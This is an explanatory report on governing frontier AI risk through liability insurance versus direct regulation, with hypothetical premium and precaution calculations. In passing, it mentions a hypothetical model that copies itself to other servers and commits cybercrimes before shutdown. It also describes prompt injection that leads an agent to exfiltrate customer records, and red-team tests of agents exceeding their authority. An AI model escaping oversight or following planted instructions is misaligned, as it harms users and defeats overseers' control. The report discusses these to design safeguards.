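# Insurance-based private governance versus direct regulation of AI risk

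## What does it mean for an insurer, rather than the state, to enforce safety?

In regulation by insurance, insurers use prices, policy conditions, inspections and refusals of cover to make their customers safer. In direct regulation, a legislature or public agency sets safety duties, and public bodies enforce them whether or not anyone has been harmed. Cars and nuclear power have long been regulated in both ways. The balance between the two is still undecided for artificial intelligence (AI). Some scholars and companies want insurers to do most of the safety enforcement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Others think insurers can at best assist public bodies that make and enforce the rules.

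### One developer under two systems

Imagine a frontier developer called Bexley, with revenue of $1 billion a year. It sells access to an AI agent, a system that forms plans and carries them out with little human oversight. Banks and hospitals use the agent in their own operations, which makes them deployers. Bexley wants liability insurance, which pays what a policyholder legally owes to people it has harmed. (First-party insurance, the other main kind, pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a wiped database.)

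Most AI risk now falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how affirmative cover, which names the AI losses it pays for, should work. Its co-authors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI companies. Bexley's year under insurance follows the paper's design, which is well ahead of ordinary practice.

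The process begins with an application, in which the insurer asks whether the agent recommends actions or executes them, how much human oversight it gets, who at Bexley is in charge of AI risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. The insurer then underwrites the risk, which means deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. Insurers have few records of past AI losses, so the underwriter orders tests. In performance evaluations, testers run the agent on ordinary work and count its failures, which gives a rough idea of how often claims will arise. In red teaming, they try to make the agent misbehave, and the worst behavior they elicit gives an idea of how expensive a claim could be.

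These estimates go into the premium, the price of the cover. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose Bexley's agents perform 500 million tasks a year, one task in 100 million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs the insurer $2 million. The insurer then expects five claims, or $10 million. It adjusts this figure in turn, taking off 10 per cent for good safeguards, adding 20 per cent because so many of the users are banks, and adding 25 per cent for accumulation, the chance that one fault produces many claims at once. That makes $13.5 million, and a profit margin of 10 per cent of the premium brings the premium to $15 million. The figures are invented, but they show how the premium puts pressure on Bexley to improve its safeguards. If a stronger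 safeguard raised the discount from 10 to 30 per cent, the premium would drop to about $11.7 million, so Bexley would save money if the safeguard cost less than $3.3 million a year.

Bexley's policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss the policy doesn't cover. Stand-alone AI policies now offer limits of up to $50 million, and Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. The insurer has testers repeat the evaluations every quarter and auditors review all of Bexley's controls every year. Bexley gets time to fix any problems they find, but if it doesn't fix them, it faces a higher premium or no renewal.

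Now a patient sues over something the agent did in a hospital. The judge who hears the case is the only public official involved at any stage. The insurer's claims adjuster reconstructs the incident from logs and compares what Bexley did with what it had promised on its application. The insurer then pays up to the policy limit or refuses the claim. It uses what the adjuster learns to set next year's application questions and price.

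Some of this enforcement already exists. Underwriters have begun to ask how a company governs its AI models and where its data comes from, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules*. The law firm Fenwick reports that at 2026 renewals, some insurers are declining AI risks altogether or excluding them from policies.

Direct regulation would place different demands on Bexley, as a law in Illinois illustrates. The state's governor signed an AI safety act on July 6, 2026, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the act, Bexley must run a risk-management programme, publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. From January 2028 it must also hire an independent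 auditor every year. It must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days and give the full report to the responsible agency or the attorney general on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A stricter statute could require a licence, which would prevent Bexley from releasing any model until an agency had approved it.

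The state can penalise Bexley for breaking a duty even if nobody was hurt, but the penalty may be small. California's 2025 act caps the penalty at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). That cap is less than a tenth of Bexley's hypothetical premium.

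### The insurer's tools and what they cost

A company that is insured against a loss has less reason to prevent it, and the resulting drop in care is called moral hazard. But the insurer gains a reason to prevent the loss, because it keeps whatever premium it doesn't pay out in claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) use this incentive in *Outsourcing Regulation* to argue for insurance as a substitute for some government safety regulation. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that insurers also have a competitive motive, since one that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

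The simplest tool is the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. If Bexley bears the first $1 million of every claim, it still has a reason to avoid small ones. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) notes that the policy limit works the same way for very large claims. Both tools reduce the insurer's sales, since they leave it less cover to charge for. Some scholars object that a deductible is merely uninsured risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) grants that they have a point but replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size. That may be true, but it shows only that a deductible can restore care that insurance had eroded. The deductible doesn't make Bexley more careful than it would have been with no insurance.

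Risk-based premiums could do that, if Bexley learns something about its own risk from them. They also let an insurer charge less to customers who choose to adopt a safeguard, whereas an agency must either require it of everyone or leave it optional. The difficulty is finding out which customers are safer. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 per cent for well-defended firms in cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. But Schwarcz and Wolff find that most cyber premiums are based on a customer's revenue or industry, because insurers can't measure its security well. A customer whose premium is set that way saves little by improving its security.

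An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover. For AI, one such condition could be the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three powers: to read untrusted input, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make important internal changes. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page then can't get the agent to read the instructions, fetch customer records and send those records out. But strict conditions drive customers to laxer competitors, and the insurer has to know which conditions prevent losses. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on AI precautions beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming.

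Audits take skilled labour and use up goodwill. Trout and colleagues admit that underwriting as thorough as theirs would put off many buyers, and they hope to replace much of it with automated tests and with usage data from cloud companies and model providers. That would suit an insurer of Bexley's customers, but an insurer of Bexley itself would rely on the policyholder for much of the evidence. Some customers also don't want the advice that follows an inspection. Baker and Swedloff repeat an industry veteran's story about directors' and officers' insurance, which covers company leaders against lawsuits such as those from shareholders. Two senior insurance officials wrote a customer detailed recommendations for avoiding losses, and the customer sent them back because it didn't want them in its files.

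An insurer that refuses to cover a company loses the entire premium, and the refusal only hurts a company that needs cover. Sometimes a lender or client insists on cover, or the law requires it through an insurance mandate, which forbids an activity unless the company carries a stated amount. Otherwise a rich company can go without cover or set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

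Denying claims is a cheap way to keep applicants honest. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that an insurer can take application forms on trust and scrutinise only those of customers who later claim. If it finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can cancel the policy and pay nothing. It must still pay investigators and lawyers, and courts may punish it for bad faith, for instance if it asked vague questions to give itself an excuse to deny claims. The method makes sense for a million motorists because it saves checking most of their forms. It would save little with a handful of frontier developers, and the first claim may be the disaster that everyone wanted to prevent. Refusing that claim would also leave the injured with only the developer's own assets to pursue.

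Safety research and lobbying affect whole industries. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and car insurers paid for crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags. Rival insurers gain from such work whether or not they helped pay for it, so insurers tend to fund it jointly. Baker and Swedloff observe that insurers sometimes approach public regulators to hand over the enforcement. When insurers lobby for a safety rule, they are asking for direct regulation that the public will pay for.

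### Why liability insurance follows liability

Throughout Bexley's year, the insurer needs to know only how much of the agent's harm Bexley will have to pay for, not how much harm the agent does in total. In 2025, the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* on frontier AI suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies bear the costs they impose on society. In comments on the draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) answered that insurance probably won't work without liability. Companies that don't expect to pay for harm have no reason to insure against it and too little reason to prevent it.

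Weil and Arnold argue that a mandate would not close the gap either. The law may not cover a harm, legislators may shield companies that meet certain standards, federal law may override state law, or courts may under-enforce the rules. In any of these cases, Bexley could hold all the insurance a statute requires while its premium no longer reflected the danger. If a new shield barred half of the claims against Bexley, then on the figures above its premium would fall from $15 million to $7.5 million, and the saving from a better safeguard would fall from $3.3 million to about $1.7 million, with just as many people hurt. Weil and Arnold therefore asked the group to put clear liability rules first, especially for harm to people who never used the product, and incentives to insure second.

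Liability can differ from harm in other ways too. If a criminal uses Bexley's model to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, in which case no claim reaches the insurer. An insurer can also reduce what its customer owes without making anyone safer. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes kept the findings of breach investigations from being shared, because plaintiffs might use them as evidence of negligence. Schwarcz and Wolff treat this as a reason to expect little from insurers. Trout, who is far more hopeful about insurance, accepts the example and wants liability for AI catastrophes to require no proof of fault, which would leave fewer issues to dispute in court.

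An insurer's financial incentive to enforce safety has a limit. In an essay for Noema, Weil describes an AI disaster so large that the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible policy. Past that point the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what a court could award, and further harm doesn't affect its finances or its insurer's.

An agency can act where no lawsuit would succeed. It could order Bexley to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons before anyone has an injury to sue over. But the agency has to know what to order, and Weil and Arnold doubt that policymakers can pick the right precautions while developers are still working out good practice. Liability leaves that choice to the company, which owes more when the damage is greater.

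### Three positions

The most ambitious position makes insurers the main enforcers. Trout argues in a 2026 essay that the regulation of frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market." He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and says he finished the underlying research before he joined. He still wants the state to pass transparency laws, clarify liability, and mandate insurance if the industry won't organise adequate cover by itself.

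Schwarcz and Wolff would keep insurers as a supplement to public rules. They expect insurers to handle some AI risks, such as crashes of self-driving cars, where data will be plentiful, but to do little to make many other AI systems safer. They prefer compulsory reporting of risks and incidents, though they concede that regulators have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Trout also supports compulsory reporting, so they disagree mostly about who should decide what Bexley must do once a danger has been reported.

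A different proposal gives the job to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state licenses to check AI developers or systems against safety outcomes. Trout's 2025 paper cites two versions, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's "regulatory markets" of 2023 and a 2025 framework by Dean Ball. A verifier sells inspections and doesn't promise to pay for accidents. Baker and Swedloff think an insurer's promise to pay makes its safety advice credible, because the insurer pays if a covered loss occurs, whereas a consultant pays only if someone proves negligence. Illinois took the opposite view of its auditors and forbade them any financial interest in the developer.

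The comparison between insurers and public agencies depends on speed, expertise, capture, coverage gaps and legitimacy. Speed is how soon a newly discovered danger changes what Bexley has to do, whether at the next policy renewal or after the next legislative session. Expertise is the ability to tell which safeguards work, which depends heavily on who can hire good testers and see the logs. Capture means that an enforcer goes easy on the firm it oversees, as an insurer might to keep a $15 million premium, or an official might in the hope of working at Bexley one day. Coverage gaps are harms for which nobody holds the developer to account. They can result from a policy exclusion or from a statutory threshold, such as the one in Illinois that exempts a developer with revenue of $400 million from the heaviest duties. Legitimacy concerns who may decide how much danger the public should accept.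 Voters in Illinois can remove the legislators who passed the act, but a patient in a hospital that uses Bexley's agent has no say in the terms of Bexley's insurance policy.

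## When does insurance produce more care than liability or a rule alone?

Liability insurance works through the courts. Economists' earlier work comparing courts with public agencies shows which weaknesses an insurer might make up for.

### Courts and agencies

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better. One is whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger. Liability works well when the company understands its own risks and costs better than an official could. An agency has the advantage when the knowledge comes from research that no single company would pay for.

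Liability also produces less care when a company can't pay for all the harm it does, because the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once damages exceed the company's assets. The company may also avoid being sued because victims never find out who hurt them or each loses too little to hire a lawyer. A rule avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on a lawsuit.

The last factor is administrative cost, which usually favours liability. Courts examine a company's conduct only after an accident, while inspectors must visit careful and careless companies. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, a court will examine its conduct about once a century, while an annual inspector will examine it a hundred times. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell later argued that this difference in frequency gives a built-in advantage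 to negligence, the rule that a company pays only if it was careless. The difference also helps to explain why courts examine conduct in more detail than inspectors do.

Frontier AI developers know their systems better than officials do, which favours liability, but the worst accidents could cost more than some developers own, which favours rules. Shavell (1984) modelled this choice in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, assuming that the regulator has imperfect information and that injurers sometimes escape suit or can't pay in full. In his model, neither tool alone reduces risk as far as it should, neither is always better, and society generally does best by combining them.

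Courts also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, point out that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity, including innovation that benefits others more than the innovator. They see a case for the state to assess companies' risks in advance and set safety standards accordingly.

Insurance gives a company more money to pay victims with, and it brings in another party that may know something about the danger. It does nothing about harms that never lead to a claim. It also loses much of liability's saving in administrative cost over regulation, because an insurer that underwrites carefully has to examine every customer every year, much as an agency would.

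### A $100 billion accident

Calder, a hypothetical developer larger than Bexley, has $20 billion in assets. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that one of its models causes an accident costing $100 billion, all of which Calder would legally owe. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. This would cut the expected harm (the accident's cost multiplied by its probability) from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so society would save $500 million a year by spending $300 million.

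Calder can't pay damages beyond the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss would fall only from $200 million to $100 million. It declines to spend $300 million for that $100 million reduction.

Now suppose an insurer agrees to pay the first $80 billion of any claim and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The precaution cuts the premium from $800 million to $400 million. Calder still stands to lose its own $20 billion on top of the insured amount, so it also keeps the $100 million saving it had before. The precaution now saves Calder $500 million, the same amount it saves society, so Calder buys it.

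The result depends on the size of the policy. For any cover up to $80 billion, Calder's yearly saving is 0.5 per cent of the cover and its own assets added together:

| Cover | Saving on premium | Saving on Calder's own losses | Total saving | Does Calder spend $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $100 million | $110 million | No |
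| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $80 billion | $400 million | $100 million | $500 million | Yes |

The price of insurance alone would make the precaution worthwhile for Calder only if it bought more than $40 billion of cover. Trout estimates, from the largest combined policies he could find, that private insurers could provide at most about $20 billion to one company. On these numbers, Calder could not buy enough cover.

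With a smaller policy, the insurer could get Calder to take the precaution only by making it a condition of cover. An insurer offering $2 billion of cover would have little reason to do so, because the precaution saves it $10 million a year in expected claims and costs Calder $300 million. A rival could drop the condition, charge $10 million more and win the customer. Even an insurer with no rivals would make more money by raising the price than by insisting on the precaution. The condition makes commercial sense only if something else is at stake. For example, a single $2 billion claim might bankrupt the insurer, or Calder's competitors might own the insurer and suffer from the public reaction to a disaster.

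The example also assumes the insurer can tell whether Calder has taken the precaution. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and Calder saves only $100 million even with $80 billion of cover.

For smaller accidents, such a policy would make matters worse. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident, which a $30 million precaution would halve. Without insurance, the precaution would save Calder $50 million in expected losses, so Calder would take it. With the first $80 billion insured at a fixed premium, the precaution would save Calder nothing, so Calder would not take it. This is moral hazard, and an insurer has a net regulatory effect only if its efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout notes that Weil's answer is to start the cover only after the company has used up its own assets. Calder would then pay for the whole $10 billion accident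 itself and would still have a reason to prevent it.

An agency could order the $300 million precaution. Society would get its $500 million saving, and nobody would have to find an $80 billion policy. But the penalty would have to be far larger than California's cap of $1 million. Calder would save $300 million by disobeying and give up a benefit of $100 million, so it would comply only if it expected to lose more than $200 million a year in penalties or if the agency could shut it down.

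The agency would also have to choose the right precaution. If it ordered one that had the same effect but cost $700 million, Calder could not refuse, and society would lose $200 million a year. An insurer with $80 billion at stake would offer a $400 million discount for the same precaution. With its own $100 million saving, Calder would gain only $500 million from a $700 million precaution, so it would rightly turn the offer down.

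### The dispute over insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue rest much of their case on that last difference. In their article for the Cato Institute, they compare a risk-based premium to a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Companies that can reduce the danger cheaply do so, and the rest pay the higher premium. The premium also gives them a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, which a rule about how to do it safely may not. An agency could in principle work out such a charge too, but unlike an insurer, it wouldn't bear the loss if it got the figure wrong.

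They also think insurers often understand a customer's risk better than the customer does. A company knows which precautions it has taken but may know little about how much each one helps. Negligence law offers little guidance, since it requires reasonable care and often leaves a court to decide afterwards what that involved. A liability insurer can turn this vague standard into specific instructions.

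Insurers can even reward precautions that mostly help other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It deters car theft generally, so much of the benefit goes to people who haven't bought one, and too few drivers would buy it on their own. An insurer covers many of the cars that benefit, so it has a reason to encourage drivers to install LoJack, and insurers have often given 20 per cent discounts to those who do. *Outsourcing Regulation* concedes, however, that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's.

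In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz challenged the whole idea that insurance produces more care. They argued that most of what insurers do, such as setting deductibles, only limits the loss of care that insurance itself causes. For example, an insurer that stopped Calder from dropping its $30 million precaution would only keep Calder as careful as it was without insurance.

To do better than that, an insurer has to spend money on safety and recover the cost. Trout reports Abraham and Schwarcz's reasons for doubting that it can. Suppose Bexley's insurer spends $5 million developing a safeguard that cuts Bexley's expected claims from $10 million a year to $6 million. At the next renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer Bexley a price based on the lower figure. Or Bexley may decide that it's now safe enough to buy less insurance. A mandate would keep Bexley from dropping its insurance,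 but the rival could still take the business.

Both camps accept that insurance has made some customers safer, but they disagree about how often that happens and under what conditions. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at reducing losses. They also don't go as far as Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat, who suspect that insurers sometimes increase risk on purpose to maintain demand for insurance.

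### What insurance could correct

Trout first looks for distortions, meaning anything that makes a company take the wrong amount of care even though the law holds it liable. Without them, the company would already take every precaution worth its cost, and insurance could only introduce moral hazard. He then asks whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct these distortions.

He expects few distortions when accidents are small, frequent and borne by customers. A developer whose chatbot keeps inventing facts will lose sales, so it has a reason to fix the problem whatever the courts do. People who never used the product can't put that pressure on the developer. Insurance therefore has the most potential for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone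 shuts it down.

Calder's problem, judgment-proofness, is the standard textbook distortion. Trout once thought it was the main distortion in AI, but he has changed his mind. In 2025 he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so an extra $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt them. It could easily bankrupt a small start-up such as Mistral or Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown enormously since then.

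But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Calder would still be judgment-proof for a $100 billion accident. His finding suggests that insurance can do only so much about the problem, not that the problem is small.

He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. He says this is only an intuition, but it leads him to look for other reasons why a developer might be careless.

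Insurance can produce more care than liability alone when a company's founders are overconfident. Suppose a company with $200 billion in assets faces the same risk as Calder, but its founders think the yearly chance of the accident is 0.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent. They believe the $300 million precaution would save them only $50 million, so they decline it, even though the company could pay for the entire accident. An insurer that covers the first $80 billion and estimates the chance correctly would take $400 million off the premium in return for the precaution. Because the discount is larger than the cost, the founders would take the precaution even if they still underestimated the danger.

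Getting them to buy the policy is difficult because it costs $800 million without the precaution, and they think it's worth $80 million. Trout concludes that the law would probably have to require the insurance, because the people who most need an outsider's estimate of the risk are the least likely to pay for one.

Trout gives some reasons to trust the insurer's estimate more than the developer's. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, and venture capital rewards founders who take big risks. The developer that moves fastest is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Regulators, by contrast, make insurers plan for rare events. European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital for a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the coming year, so it can't ignore an accident with a 1 per cent chance. Still, no insurer has records of AI catastrophes to learn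 from, and Trout admits that the lack of data hurts insurers as well as developers.

Competition also distorts how much care developers take. Money spent on preventing catastrophes can't be spent on a better model, and a start-up that falls behind may close before it ever has an accident. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears being ruined by lawsuits may take more care than it should. A company that mainly fears poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest.

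Premiums won't necessarily help with this. If a developer can already pay for its accidents and judges the risk correctly, a fair premium equals the losses it already expected, so it has no more reason to invest in safety than before. But an insurer has no stake in which developer wins the race. It could hold all of them to the same minimum standard, so none would fall behind by meeting it. Trout expects insurers to enforce only a minimum, since they have no reason to work out the ideal balance between safety and speed.

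His evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk is suggestive. He cites news reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers said safety research should have more or much more priority. The reports are direct evidence of what developers do, but the survey measures opinion and can't be used to work out how much a developer should spend on safety.

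When an AI developer publishes a safety discovery, its rivals can use it for free, so each developer has a reason to leave the research to others. A disaster caused by one developer may also turn the public against the whole industry.

Even well-meaning developers can release a dangerous model by mistake. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. An insurer that covered all five could fund research that helped them all and give each a second opinion.

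Two more distortions arise when people expect not to bear the cost of an accident. A manager who expects to leave in three years gains little from preventing an accident that happens once a century, but an insurance premium puts part of the accident's cost into this year's accounts. A company may also expect the government to rescue it or pay for the clean-up, which economists call charity hazard. Trout is less sure how much insurance would help with charity hazard, because no private policy could replace all the public money.

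### Whether insurers would make the effort

Whether an insurer tries to make a customer more careful depends a lot on the size of the policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can afford to send engineers to one customer with a $2 billion policy, but not to 2,000 customers with $1 million policies.

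When a risk is new, insurers prefer to sell small policies, wait for claims and adjust their prices as they learn. They can't do this with catastrophes, because the first claim might ruin them, so they usually exclude catastrophes or leave the market. This is a problem for the case for insurance, since insurers least want to cover the accidents for which insurance could do the most good. Trout replies that once insurers have to cover such risks, they can't safely wait for claims and so must study the danger beforehand.

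Some risks are hard to control at any size. Asbestos injured workers in the 1950s and 1960s, but the wave of lawsuits came decades later. With a delay that long, an underwriter can charge too little and leave the losses to a successor, and the customer may no longer exist by the time its premium should rise. Deliberate misuse is also hard to control, because criminals adapt to the precautions an insurer demands.

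Who owns the insurer also affects how much care insurance produces. A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, so they keep what it saves by preventing accidents and have a reason to monitor each other. Trout says nearly all the best-known successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals.

A pure captive would probably add little care. If Calder insured itself through one, the premium would go from one part of Calder to another, and a discount would save the group nothing. Unless the captive bought cover from outside insurers, the group would still have only $20 billion to lose. Trout expects even less care from public compensation funds that charge everyone the same rate, such as the American oil-spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel that is the same for careless and careful oil companies.

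Competition among insurers gives each one a reason to find cheap precautions, as Ben-Shahar and Logue say, but it also lets rivals copy those precautions and lets customers avoid strict conditions by switching insurers. A single insurer for the whole industry would keep the benefit of its own research, which is why Trout's proposal for frontier AI would probably lead to a monopoly.

When liability depends on negligence, a monopoly insurer may have a reason to keep safety standards from rising. In practice, courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers every developer could therefore keep claims down by holding them all to the usual practice and preventing that practice from becoming more demanding. It would improve the worst developers but might oppose safety research that raised the standard for everyone.

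This gives Trout another reason to prefer strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the public worse off even if it reduced accidents. Many victims already have health insurance. If the developer's insurer must also cover their injuries, people pay for the same protection twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of AI products. Geistfeld therefore considers strict liability worthwhile only if the gain in safety exceeds that extra cost. His objection seems strongest for everyday injuries, which ordinary health policies already cover. Trout would apply strict liability only to a narrow set of catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where the duplicated cost may be small compared with the harm.

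## What do those who want insurers to enforce AI safety propose?

Early legal writing about AI accidents mostly asked who should be liable for them. In *Insuring AI*, Lior (2022) argued that policymakers also needed insurance as a way to influence how people build and use AI. The examples were smaller in scale than those in the present debate: a robotic security guard that runs over a toddler, and a chatbot that slanders someone online. Lior also hoped that insurance could prevent some legal disputes over blame.

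The toddler's parents might have to sue the owner of the building, the robot's manufacturer and the company that wrote its software, and each could blame the other two. If a single insurer had promised to pay for any injury the robot caused, the parents could collect without proving which of the three was at fault. Before setting a price, the insurer would also want to know how well the robot detects small children. But an ordinary liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so the insurer would argue about who was to blame. Lior's hope depends on a law or a policy that lets victims collect without proving fault.

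Three of the six earlier proposals that Lior reviewed concerned self-driving vehicles, for which compulsory motor insurance was an obvious model. In slides for an actuarial society in 2023, Lior still described discussion of insurance in AI governance as limited. Since then, a start-up has begun certifying AI agents for insurance, and legal scholars have worked out what an insurance mandate for frontier developers might require.

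### A voluntary market

The start-up is Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025. Its founders set out their ambitions that month in an essay, *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Their favourite precedent is Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire problem by rewarding safe building, and they think insurers can do the same for AI.

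AIUC combines a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that this financial incentive was the point. In the magazine's examples, a policy could pay for the consequences when a sales agent exposes customers' personal data or a financial assistant misquotes tax information.

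The standard is called AIUC-1. Its July 15, 2026 release has 51 requirements in force, according to the *Response to Consultation* that the company AIUC sent to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Fifteen of the requirements concern accountability, such as naming who approves changes to the system and logging what the agent did. Twelve concern safety, ten security, eight data and privacy, and four reliability. The last two concern harm to society and require a company to "implement or document" safeguards against the use of its system for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

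The standard is strictest about testing. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside its intended scope, invented facts and misuse of its tools. Some measures a layperson might expect to be required are optional, including a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review and a way for people to intervene while the agent is working.

AIUC explains how this would work for an agent that might issue a refund without permission. The company that runs the agent must restrict it to approved tools, limit the number or size of its transactions, and record every tool it uses. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. The test report lists what went wrong, what the company fixed and whether the fix survived a second test. The company may also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but the standard treats that as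 a supplement. The company, not the tester, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Auditors accredited under AIUC-1 check the controls of a company seeking a certificate, while AIUC runs the technical tests itself. AIUC then reviews all the material and decides whether to issue the certificate. The company must be reassessed every year. AIUC admits it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and it warns that heavy reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could make many companies wrongly confident at the same time. It also says a certificate doesn't guarantee safety.

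ElevenLabs (2026), whose voice agents handle customer support, sales and scheduling for other businesses, announced on February 11 that it was the first company with a live AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for such agents. Its customers had deployed more than three million of them. ElevenLabs reported that the agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios modelled on real AI failures. Some involved prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that the agent reads. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the company said the results had enabled "leading insurers" to offer a policy for the actions of its customers' agents.

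The 5,835 tests can find many weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate how often claims will arise. If an agent passed all of them, and they were a fair sample of its ordinary work, that would statistically rule out a failure rate much above one in 2,000. Bexley, the hypothetical developer, had one claim for every 100 million tasks. An insurer would need a vastly larger sample to tell an agent with that record from one that was ten times worse. The tests also put agents under attack, so the failure rate in testing may be very different from the rate in normal use. The tests are better suited to comparing agents and to finding faults that a company can fix before the policy starts.

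AIUC's market also starts with accidents that drive customers away, the kind where Trout expects insurance to do the least to make companies more careful. ElevenLabs' press release presented its policy as a "new trust standard for enterprise AI deployment," which suggests that it bought the cover at least partly to win business. Winning business is a good reason for a vendor to accept testing, but it gives a frontier developer little reason to insure strangers against a catastrophe.

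The idea has some support outside the insurance business. Miranda Bogen and Tina Park argued for it in a 2025 paper connected with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, by Dawson and Wahl, summarises Bogen and Park's argument that private insurance can govern AI through what insurers cover, on what terms, and what customers must do to keep their cover. The last of these matters most for AI agents, because a customer can change an agent's model, tools or permissions long after the insurer first tested it. Dawson and Wahl want insurers to base their decisions on tests and on evidence of how a company manages its AI. They write for Armilla, an AI insurance firm that, like AIUC, stands to gain if insurers do so.

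### Two ways to write a mandate

If insurance is voluntary, insurers can't influence a developer that doesn't want it. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* therefore recommends mandatory insurance for certain AI applications and strict liability for some AI harms. It also recommends easing the law for technologies that prove safer, as self-driving cars might.

Trout first used nuclear power as the model for an insurance mandate in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He reasoned that AI catastrophes would be so large that insurers would have to pool their money to cover them. A pool would also avoid the problem of rivals copying its safety research. He concluded that insurers might regulate catastrophic AI risk more effectively than public institutions currently could.

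By 2025, Trout thought the result would depend on how legislators wrote the mandate, and he compared a bad version with a good one. In the bad version, many developers and deployers would have to insure many kinds of harm, but only up to about $100 million each. Insurers could add exclusions, and almost any insurer would qualify, including a pure captive.

Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, partly to collect claims data before their rivals did. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, one industry insider told Trout, an insurer might at best set up a working group on the subject and at worst add it to the duties of someone who was already too busy. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. The mandate would probably lead insurers to remove AI cover from their older policies and sell it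 separately, which would help businesses know what cover they had. But Trout thinks the mandate would do little or nothing to make AI safer.

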